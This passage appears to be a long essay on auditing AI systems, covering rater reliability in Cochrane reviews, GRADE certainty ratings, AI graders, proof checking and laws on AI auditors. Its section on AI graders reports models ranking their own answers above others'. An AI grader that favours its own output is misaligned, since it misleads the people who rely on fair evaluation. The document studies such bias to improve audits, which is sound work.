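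Cochrane's handbook recommends pairing people from complementary disciplines, such as a methodologist and a topic specialist. It also recommends that forms include a "cannot tell" option and that anyone who makes a judgement copy out the passage it rests on. An adjudicator can then see whether two graders read the same sentence differently or one of them missed it. The handbook also says teams should keep the original entries after they agree on a final version, because otherwise nobody can measure how often the pair disagreed.

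### Why a structured form is not enough

Deciding whether a study is biased takes more judgement than copying a number. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, divides the decision into five areas: assignment of patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. In each area the rater answers set questions, such as whether the people enrolling patients could have known which treatment came next. The answers lead to a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

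Raters can disagree even when they use a highly structured tool. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people apply the tool to 70 trials. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.16, no better than the average for journal reviewers, who often have no such tool. Kappa was 0.45 for the assignment of patients and as low as 0.04 for departures from the planned treatment.

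*Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, an earlier conference abstract on the project by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, describes the raters' expertise as medium to high and adds that they did no practice round together before starting. The raters later named their poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter as one of the main difficulties, along with new terminology and the wording of the questions. People who know research methods can evidently struggle to apply them in an unfamiliar field, which supports Cochrane's advice about mixed pairs.

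A later paper, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), describes an attempt to raise agreement between raters in a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis, which included 16 trials. Four raters first practised on five trials, and their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). The team then wrote instructions for the review on how to answer each of the tool's questions for this disease and these treatments.

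| | Kappa for the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Five trials, before the instructions | −0.15 |
| First five trials, with the instructions | 0.11 |
| Remaining 11 trials, with the instructions | 0.42 |

The improvement is encouraging but may partly have other causes. The raters had more practice by the end, and the last 11 trials may have been easier to judge. If the first two rows cover the same five trials, as seems likely from the numbers, the fairest comparison is between −0.15 and 0.11, and 0.11 is still poor.

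Practising and writing the instructions took about 40 hours. The average time per trial then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, so with four raters the team may have saved that much time on the remaining trials. An AI auditor should expect to spend a similar amount of time preparing. A rubric with the rule "fail any answer that omits important safety information" leaves each grader to decide what is important. The panel needs to work through some real answers together and write down, for instance, whether an answer about ibuprofen must mention kidney disease when the patient's age is unknown.

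Sending people instructions doesn't ensure that they follow them. Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, in *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, found that many teams used the RoB2 tool in ways its guidance does not allow. Having reviewers reach a consensus in pairs doesn't ensure that different pairs agree, either. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* looked at studies that appeared in more than one Cochrane review and were assessed with a related tool for studies without random assignment. Different pairs had often given the same study different verdicts, although the members of each pair had presumably agreed with each other.

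More supervision seems to help. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, junior and senior assessors agreed more than 70% of the time on three-quarters of the items. The researchers credit detailed guidance, training, supervised practice, spot checks by senior assessors, and a requirement to support every response with a quotation. They didn't test these measures separately, and raw agreement can overstate a panel's reliability. Still, requiring quotations takes little effort and makes mistakes easier to find.

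### Rating how certain the result is

A review team may trust a result from ten large trials more than the same result from two small ones. GRADE is a widely used system for rating this certainty. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the team lowers the rating if it finds serious problems in any of five areas. Cochrane recommends that two people make these decisions independently before agreeing on a rating.

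No standard version exists for AI audits, but the five areas fit them quite well. Take the claim that physicians find OpenEvidence more accurate than general-purpose models:

- Risk of bias: OpenEvidence supplied the questions and recruited the physicians in the study that supports the claim.
- Inconsistency: the NYU Langone physicians preferred the general models overall, though the two studies were closer on correctness.
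- Indirectness: the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, while most doctors use an app.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval around OpenEvidence's lead was fairly narrow, so this is not a serious concern.
- Publication bias: a company that commissions a comparison may never release an unfavourable one, and outsiders can't count the missing studies.

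Serious doubts in two or three areas would probably make a GRADE-style rating low or very low. The claim could still be true, but a hospital would know not to base a large purchase on it. The narrow confidence interval alone would have made the claim seem reliable enough to justify that purchase.

### Who sits on a guideline panel

A guideline panel uses a systematic review of the evidence to decide what doctors should do, so it needs a wider range of people than the review does. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards call for clinicians, several kinds of methodologist, and representatives of the people the guideline will affect. The representatives should include a current or former patient and someone from a patients' organisation, at least when the panel chooses its questions and reviews its draft. The standards also limit the number of members with conflicts of interest.

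The clinicians know which treatments are practical and which patients the trials left out. The methodologists can tell them when a favourite study is too weak to support a recommendation. Patients know which outcomes matter to them. A cancer specialist may focus on how long patients survive, while a patient may care more about being able to work during treatment. The chair keeps the discussion to the agreed procedure and makes sure that a junior methodologist can contradict a famous surgeon, which is harder for a chair with strong views on the topic.

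An AI audit panel needs the same range. Patients can't judge whether a drug dose is right, but they can say whether they would have understood a warning and whether they would prefer a cautious answer or a complete one. Those opinions should go into the rubric before anyone starts grading. For an audit of legal advice, the equivalent might be people who have represented themselves in court.

Guideline developers often have one team review the evidence and a separate panel make the recommendations. An auditor could do the same. If the graders found that a system makes serious errors in 3% of its answers, a panel that includes hospital staff and patients would decide whether that rate is acceptable. Graders may be tempted to soften a harsh verdict if they know it will lead the hospital to drop a popular tool.

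### What carries over to an AI audit

The greatest difference is that a paper stays the same after publication, while an AI system can change quickly. Two review teams can read the same trial ten years apart, but an auditor who repeats a question to a chatbot a week later may get a different answer, because the developer has updated the system or because its answers vary between attempts. The auditor therefore has to save every answer with its date, settings and version. If the system changes during the audit, the auditor should report the results from before and after the change separately or start again.

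Auditors also need to adapt how review teams use protocols. Review teams publish their full plans in advance, but if an auditor publishes the test questions in advance, the developer can train the system on them. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Changing even one word in the file would change the code. When the auditor releases the questions after the test, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that they are the original ones.

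| Practice | Version for an AI audit | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three reviewers judge each paper | At least two graders judge each answer, and a second panel regrades a sample | Judgements of originality and importance |
| The editor chooses the reviewers | The auditor chooses the graders, and the developer may only suggest or object | The editor's freedom to discount a friendly review |
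| A statistician reviews the paper | A statistician helps to plan the audit | Waiting until the work is finished |
| The team registers a protocol | The auditor publishes the plan and a hash of the questions | Publishing every detail in advance |
| The team states its inclusion rules | The auditor states which user queries qualify and how many were removed | A public literature that anyone can search again |
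| Two people extract data independently | Two people grade without seeing each other's verdicts | Going back to the source later, unless the auditor saved the answers |
| Raters use a risk-of-bias tool | Assessors ask who chose the questions, graders and settings | RoB 2's own questions, which are about treatments and patients |
| The team rates certainty with GRADE | The auditor gives a certainty rating with the accuracy figure | Pooling many studies of a treatment that stays the same |
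| A mixed panel writes the guideline | Specialists, methodologists and users agree on the rubric and the acceptable error rate | A timetable of several years |

Speed may be the hardest of these to reconcile with quality. A guideline can take years to produce, but a developer may replace a model within months. An auditor can recruit the panel, write the instructions and build a stock of unpublished questions once, then reuse all three for each new version. Some medical researchers already do something similar with "living" systematic reviews, which they update whenever important new evidence appears.

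### Standards already adapted to medical AI

Medical researchers have begun to adapt their reporting checklists for AI. TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, extends an older standard for reporting on models that predict patients' outcomes. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and which apply depends on the kind of study and the task. Under the checklist, researchers should report the qualifications of any people who assessed a model's output, the instructions they received and how well they agreed. Readers can use those details to decide whether the assessors were suited to the task.

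CHART, also from 2025, has 12 items and 39 sub-items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers have to identify the exact model and version, say how they wrote the prompts and when they entered them, and explain what they counted as good performance. Because chatbots change, nobody can repeat a test if the paper says only that the researchers "asked ChatGPT."

PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, helps readers judge the quality of prediction models, their risk of bias and whether they suit the reader's own patients. Like RoB 2, it has set questions about separate areas, in this case the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. It is better suited to a model that estimates a patient's risk of stroke than to a chatbot that explains what a stroke is, because the chatbot's answer has no single predicted outcome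 to compare with what happened.

A study can follow a reporting standard perfectly and still be poor. For example, it might report in full that two medical students graded 20 answers with a kappa of 0.1. Journals also can't count on researchers or reviewers to use a checklist just because it exists. In the trials Cochrane reviewed, emails reminding reviewers to check the items probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work. An editor or hospital that wants to rely on CHART should ask for the completed checklist, with a page number for each item, and have someone look up the pages.

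## AI graders and systems that outperform their auditors

The NYU physicians gave 1,800 grades to compare six systems on 100 questions. A developer that updates its model every few months can't recruit such a panel each time. Many evaluators therefore use an AI grader, a language model that grades another system's answers. Someone must check the AI grader too, which becomes difficult if the system being tested outperforms the people available to do the checking.

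### How an AI grader works

The evaluator gives the AI grader a prompt containing the question, the system's answer and an instruction to return a verdict in a fixed form. The grader may compare the answer with a reference answer, check it against one criterion in a rubric, or pick the better of two answers. A program then calculates the score from the verdicts. Careful evaluators fix the grader's model version and the prompt in advance, hide which system wrote each answer, and shuffle the answers, because an answer's position in a list can affect its rank.

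Researchers validate an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones or by giving it answers whose correct verdict they already know. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did both in *From Small to Large*, where Claude Sonnet 5 checked free-text answers to medical exam questions against the answer key. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. An outside expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. However, the expert was a veterinarian and saw the grader's verdict and reasons before judging each case, which makes it easier to agree.

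Grading without an answer key is much harder. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the numbers, text and figures. One of the two, Pixtral-Large, was more reliable when it graded the reviews against the list of planted errors, and a human who rechecked 63 of those verdicts agreed with 92.1%. Both models are old, and newer ones probably find more errors, but an auditor still needs to validate a grader on the task it will do.

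### Two results that seem to conflict

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, checks answers against physicians' criteria one at a time. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. The agreement score was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 among the physicians.

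These figures are macro-F1 scores. An F1 score for the verdict "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. If 77% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.43. GPT-4.1 did far better. But the physicians' verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, so they can't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the many thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

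Feng and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same blinded pairs of Real-POCQi answers that physicians had judged. The physicians had preferred OpenEvidence's answers. The AI graders usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the others, and their verdicts were more lopsided than the physicians'.

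Averaged over the five criteria, the Kendall correlation with the physicians' ranking of the four systems was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. These correlations mean the models agreed with the physicians on the order of about 4.4, 3.8 and 2.4 of the six possible pairs, respectively, while random ranking would average three. Combining the models into a jury gave a correlation of −0.067.

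This measure is somewhat harsh, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, yet an AI grader that reversed them would lose credit for the pair. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers even though the physicians had placed them last on all five criteria.

The two studies are compatible because the graders had different jobs. For HealthBench, physicians had already written down what a good answer should contain, whereas the Real-POCQi graders had to decide that for themselves. The studies also measured different things, and a grader can match individual verdicts fairly well but still rank the systems wrongly.

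### Why agreement with humans does not prove correctness

Suppose each physician misgrades 20% of answers roughly at random, while an AI grader misgrades only 15%, but always in favour of longer answers. The AI grader will agree with a typical physician more often than another physician does. But over hundreds of answers, the physicians' errors will largely cancel out, while the AI grader's will all help the system that writes longer answers. Running the same grader again won't correct this bias.

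Physicians can also share an outdated belief, and an AI grader that correctly rejects it will then seem less reliable than one that repeats it. Agreement with humans is therefore a poor test of a grader that might be more accurate than they are, though it is a reasonable test of one that is supposed to imitate them.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used agreement to compare four AI models with specialists. The models and experts filled in the same questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts judged each paper, and the researchers tested whether adding a model changed how well the group agreed. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no significant difference overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered agreement, partly because they too readily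 accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

At least two of the three experts chose the same option on 92% of the multiple-choice items, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. A model could therefore agree with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other without being especially accurate. With 24 papers, the study could also have missed a modest difference. GPT-5 scored how much the free-text answers overlapped, including its own. The researchers thought any bias toward its own answers was negligible because it was comparing content rather than choosing a winner, and they checked a sample of its scores.

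The models were weakest at criticising methods. They often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. A review team could reasonably let such a model extract the findings, but should still have a methodologist judge whether to believe them.

### Do AI graders favour their own answers?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 Real-POCQi questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven:

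self-preference = average rank from the other models − rank from its own model

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answers than the other models do on average. It was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest figure, 2.94. Based on the published averages, it ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

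Claude Opus 5's low self-preference of 0.97 doesn't mean it is a fairer grader. The other graders already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its self-preference could not have been higher than about 1.0.

Removing the rubric left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26. Showing the graders who had written each answer reduced it by 0.09. Hiding names, a sensible precaution with human graders, evidently does little to stop a model from preferring answers like its own. Those answers may match the model's style or its criteria for what a good answer contains. Ansari and colleagues' physician review is incomplete, so nobody can yet say whether each model or its seven rivals judged that model's answers more accurately.

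Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation for AI graders' apparent preference for their own answers. A model that got a question wrong may later prefer its wrong answer to a correct one because it doesn't understand the subject. To separate this from favouritism, they replaced the model's answer with an equally poor one from another model and asked it to choose again. If it chose the other model's answer just as often, it had shown no preference for its own.

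Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some of the effect was real, since one Gemma model still chose its own inferior answers 22.9 percentage points more often than other models' inferior answers. Their tests used mostly older models, and the study by Ansari and colleagues had no such control, so the two studies don't show how much of the 1.22 places is favouritism.

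The remedy for an unreliable grader depends on why it is unreliable. If it favours its own style, the auditor should use a grader from another company. If it can't answer the questions itself, switching companies may not help, and the auditor needs a grader that has shown it can answer them. A hospital can guard against both problems by excluding models related to any system being tested, then having the remaining candidate graders answer some questions whose correct answers are well established. Using a larger jury of models doesn't replace these steps, because its members may share the same weaknesses. In the cancer study, the models' free-text answers resembled one another more than the experts' answers did.

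### AI as an auditor of reference answers

AI can help find mistakes in the answer keys that AI graders depend on. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used AI to help find mistakes in the key for MedCalc-Bench, the test of clinical calculators. The benchmark's makers had used GPT-4 to pick the relevant facts out of patients' notes and programs to calculate the reference answers.

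The audit had three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each of the 1,047 reference answers in the test set five times. It flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors in at least four of the five checks.
2. Gemini separately recalculated the answers without seeing the originals, again five times. It could also reply that the notes didn't contain enough information. This suggested that at least 27.3% of the originals were wrong or impossible to calculate.
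3. Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the original and recalculated answers differed most. They agreed with Gemini's answer on 37 (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%).

In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, giving a value no living person could have. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

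The physicians confirmed that many of the original answers were wrong, but also rejected about a quarter of Gemini's. The 50 questions were the most disputed, so neither rate applies to the whole benchmark. Only one physician judged each question, and all three physicians co-wrote the study. The two estimates of around 27% came from the same model, so they support each other less than they seem to.

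Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher when Ye and colleagues graded them against the new answers. Some of that rise could come from the models making the same mistakes as Gemini, but the physicians' verdicts suggest that most of it is real.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a similar audit in November 2026 on four sets of medical questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. It chose its own answer to each question before rating the answer key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

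| Why the researchers chose the question | Questions | Keys flagged | Keys rated plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| All twelve models missed it | 107 | 65 | 18 |
| All twelve models got it right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 612 | 125 | 22 |

The researchers chose 552 of the 612 questions because models had missed or disputed them, and most of the flags were for ambiguity or a second defensible answer. The audit therefore doesn't show that a fifth of medical answer keys are faulty. It flagged none of the 60 easy questions, but even if the auditor made no mistakes, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% among such questions. Opus 5.5 may also share some mistakes with the key and the twelve models. The audit didn't cover another 1,076 questions, which belonged to none of the three groups.

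Clinicians have not yet judged the 125 flagged questions. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the ranking only where two models had been tied. A clinician with limited time should start with the 22 answer keys rated wrong, then check a random sample of unflagged ones to see what the AI missed.

### When the system is better than the grader

All these checks end with a human expert whose judgement is supposed to be better than the machine's. OpenAI tested that assumption when it built HealthBench. It asked physicians to write the best response they could to some of the benchmark's conversations, either from scratch or starting from AI models' responses. Physicians improved on the responses of models available in September 2024, but made no measurable improvement to those of the April 2025 models.

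HealthBench's own rubrics and AI grader produced those scores. The rubrics reward completeness, which favors models that write at length, and doctors don't normally write long chat replies. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had become better doctors, but it suggests that the physicians could no longer reliably find what was missing from an answer, which is a large part of a grader's job.

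In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians followed 50.5% of the applicable guideline recommendations when working alone and 70.0% after seeing an AI system's advice. Their unaided errors were mostly omitted tests, treatments and safety checks rather than dangerous proposals. Some of the cases would normally go to hospital specialists, so a better-matched group would probably have done better. Still, a grader who wouldn't think of a test is unlikely to notice that the system omitted it too.

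Letting a weaker expert overrule a stronger system can also make the result worse. *RareLens* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans working with AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. This tended to happen when the AI was the better one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The people in these studies were making decisions, not auditing, but an auditor who rejects a system's answers faces the same problem.

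A grader's errors can make an accurate system look much worse than it is. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a grader correctly judges 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The grader passes 760 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the system appears to be 77% accurate instead of 95%. Of the 230 answers the grader fails, 190 are right. If a new version of the system gets 990 right, its apparent accuracy rises only to 79.4%, although it makes a fifth as many errors.

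An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct the average:

true accuracy = (pass rate + share of wrong answers caught − 1) / (share of right answers passed + share of wrong answers caught − 1)

In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1), or 95%. But the correction doesn't show which 50 answers were wrong. The auditor also has to estimate the grader's error rates on questions with known answers, which are usually easier than the questions on which the system outperforms the grader.

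### What can replace judging the answer

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a number, even if finding them took years of computing. An auditor who can find a check like this doesn't need to be as capable as the system.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came from work with the company's Claude model and ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann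 Hypothesis* (2026).

People still had to make sure that the computer had checked the right claim. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known set, has a real part of one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal version for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A number theorist who could never have found the proof can read that statement and its definitions and confirm that they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. It also helps that the statement was written before anyone had a proof to fit it to.

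Some mathematicians now wait for a computer to check their proofs before they publish. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on equations of fluid flow, released three results with Lean-checked proofs in September 2026. He held back another because its check had not finished.

Replication can test a system's experimental predictions. If a system predicts that a compound will conduct electricity at a certain temperature, another laboratory can make the compound and measure it. The chemists need to know how to do that well, but they don't need to understand why the system proposed the compound. Replication may take months, and a failed attempt may only mean that someone used an impure ingredient.

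An auditor can check predictions against later outcomes by storing the system's answers with their dates and comparing them with what happens. This works well for an assessment of a tumour that a surgeon will soon remove, or a forecast that comes due next week. For treatment advice, where one patient's recovery proves little, the auditor needs a trial that compares patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors didn't.

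**Checking sources step by step** breaks a long answer into claims that a less expert person can verify. *Does the Citation Matter?* did this for Google's AI-written search summaries, using a model called HallOumi to compare each statement with the pages it cited. After correcting for the model's errors, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

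People without clinical training could review HallOumi's source checks, and they agreed with it on 81 of 100 statements. But how well the sources supported a summary was unrelated to its accuracy under the physicians' rubrics. Source checks also miss whatever the answer left out, so they can't replace a test of accuracy.

### What experts decide once a proof is checked

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

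For a bank or government that uses lattice cryptography, the proof left the important questions open. A panel of cryptographers took them up in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026):

- **Meaning:** what the theorem implies for real systems. A statement about how work grows with size doesn't by itself give the cost of breaking a key of one particular size.
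- **Scope:** whether the attack reaches the methods people use. The panel found that it does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages.
- **Consequences:** what to do next. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. None of these conclusions could have come from Lean, because they depend on how people use cryptography and on what they expect attackers to do. They are also less certain than the proofs. The panel's forecast that the attack will improve is an expert opinion that only later research can confirm or refute.

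It also matters who answers these questions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two earlier attacks, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. The company itself stated that neither affected systems in use. That may well be correct, but a developer has an interest in making its model's discoveries sound impressive and safe. For the lattice results, readers could compare Anthropic's account with an outside panel's.

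### Why history and much of law lack such checks

A historian can't use a proof checker such as Lean to verify that a town rebelled because of a new tax, since there are no agreed rules for deriving a motive from a charter. Nobody can rerun the rebellion without the tax, and later events rarely settle such questions. Historians can check that a document exists, that the translation is sound and that the dates fit, but an account can pass all those checks and still be wrong about why people acted.

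Lawyers have more ways to check an answer. They can confirm that a case is real and still binding, and a program may be able to check a payment calculated under a contract's precise rules. Deciding what counts as "reasonable care" in a new situation still takes judgement. A court may eventually rule on the question, but the ruling partly creates the correct answer, so a system that predicted otherwise did not necessarily reason badly.

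If a system surpasses the best historians or lawyers, an auditor will have trouble telling a better argument from a more persuasive one. The auditor can ask specialists with opposing views to look for evidence the answer ignores, and report which objections the answer survives. Historians can also run a partial version of the outcome test. An archive that has just opened a collection could ask the system what the unread letters are likely to show, store its predictions, and let historians compare them with the letters. Accurate predictions would be some evidence that the system understands the period, but the historians would still have to decide what the letters mean.

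## What laws and standards require of AI auditors

In most places, anyone can publish an audit of how accurately an AI system answers medical, legal or historical questions. The laws and standards that set conditions for AI auditors mostly cover safety, security or how a company manages its AI, so the expertise they require is in those subjects. Medical-device law is the main exception.

### European rules

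The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to check certain high-risk products before sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's developer, the developer's competitors and any other business with an economic interest in the system. It also can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

The Act requires bodies that check AI systems to have "the requisite competence in the specific field". A strict regulator could take this to mean that a body checking a medical system needs doctors. But the Act's staffing requirement is for knowledge of "the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing" and of the Act's own requirements, which engineers and compliance lawyers could probably satisfy by themselves.

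As adopted, the Act lets developers check most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body. These systems include tools that help judges research and interpret the law. The developer of such a tool must state its accuracy in the instructions, but no outside lawyer has to confirm the figure. These duties do not yet apply.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the EU's AI Office on general-purpose models and can warn it about serious risks. Members must have "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI" and be independent of AI developers. The European Commission may choose people who also know medicine or biology, but the Act doesn't require it to.

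The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring subject knowledge. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks. Evaluators must understand the risk they are testing for and have experience testing models. There are exceptions, for instance if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

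The main risks listed in the code are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer therefore needs someone who understands biology to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, but the code doesn't require a cardiologist to check whether it gives the right dose of a heart drug.

### Standards and professional certificates

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to assign responsibility for its AI and deal with risks. The certifier's auditors need to understand AI and management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a more general standard for certifiers, they should also know the client's business sector well enough to follow its terminology and practices, and the certifier may not sell consulting on management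 systems.

An auditor with that knowledge could judge whether a legal software company has a sensible procedure for correcting errors. But deciding whether a particular answer about contract law is wrong requires a lawyer, and certification doesn't involve grading the system's answers. A vendor that presents its certificate as proof of accuracy is overstating what the auditors checked.

Individuals can also earn certificates. In 2025, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced one called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised qualification in auditing or a related field, and the exam covers AI governance, AI operations and auditing techniques. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance.

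Neither exam tests whether a candidate can recognise a wrong diagnosis or a misread charter. The certificates are more relevant to the person who organises an accuracy audit than to the people who grade the answers.

### American states and cities

A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. The city's rules say the auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but they set no professional qualifications. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a guide to designing such rules by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites the law as a warning because its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

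State laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, deal with catastrophic risks. California and New York require developers to publish information about how they manage those risks. The Illinois legislature went further and passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. By October 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) was listing SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

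Other states have been considering who the auditors should be:

- **Virginia:** a law, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, ordered a study of independent verification organisations, and of whether the state could license them if the study favoured the idea. The report was due on 1 November 2026.
- **New York:** a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July would have third parties verify that developers comply with safety requirements.
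- **California:** the sponsors of two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, announced in June that they would amend them to work together on standards for independent assessors, as reported in MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the idea behind the original SB 813, which would give companies some legal immunity if they proved they met safety standards. An auditor's competence matters even more under such a scheme because a mistaken certificate could make it harder for an injured person to sue.

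### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

Frontier model developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own published safety plans. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

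Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the safety plans are good enough and report at least every six months. To get a licence, it would have to describe its methods and its staff's "technical qualifications", and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

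The bill doesn't specify which qualifications would be enough. A Commerce official would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on who gets a licence. A licensed body could also subcontract work to specialists. Virologists might therefore take part, but the bill has no comparable role for people who could check ordinary medical or legal answers.

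The bill mostly does not cover those answers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, one at a time, would not meet that definition.

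The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, one congressman was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In October the FRONTIER Act was still a bill before Congress.

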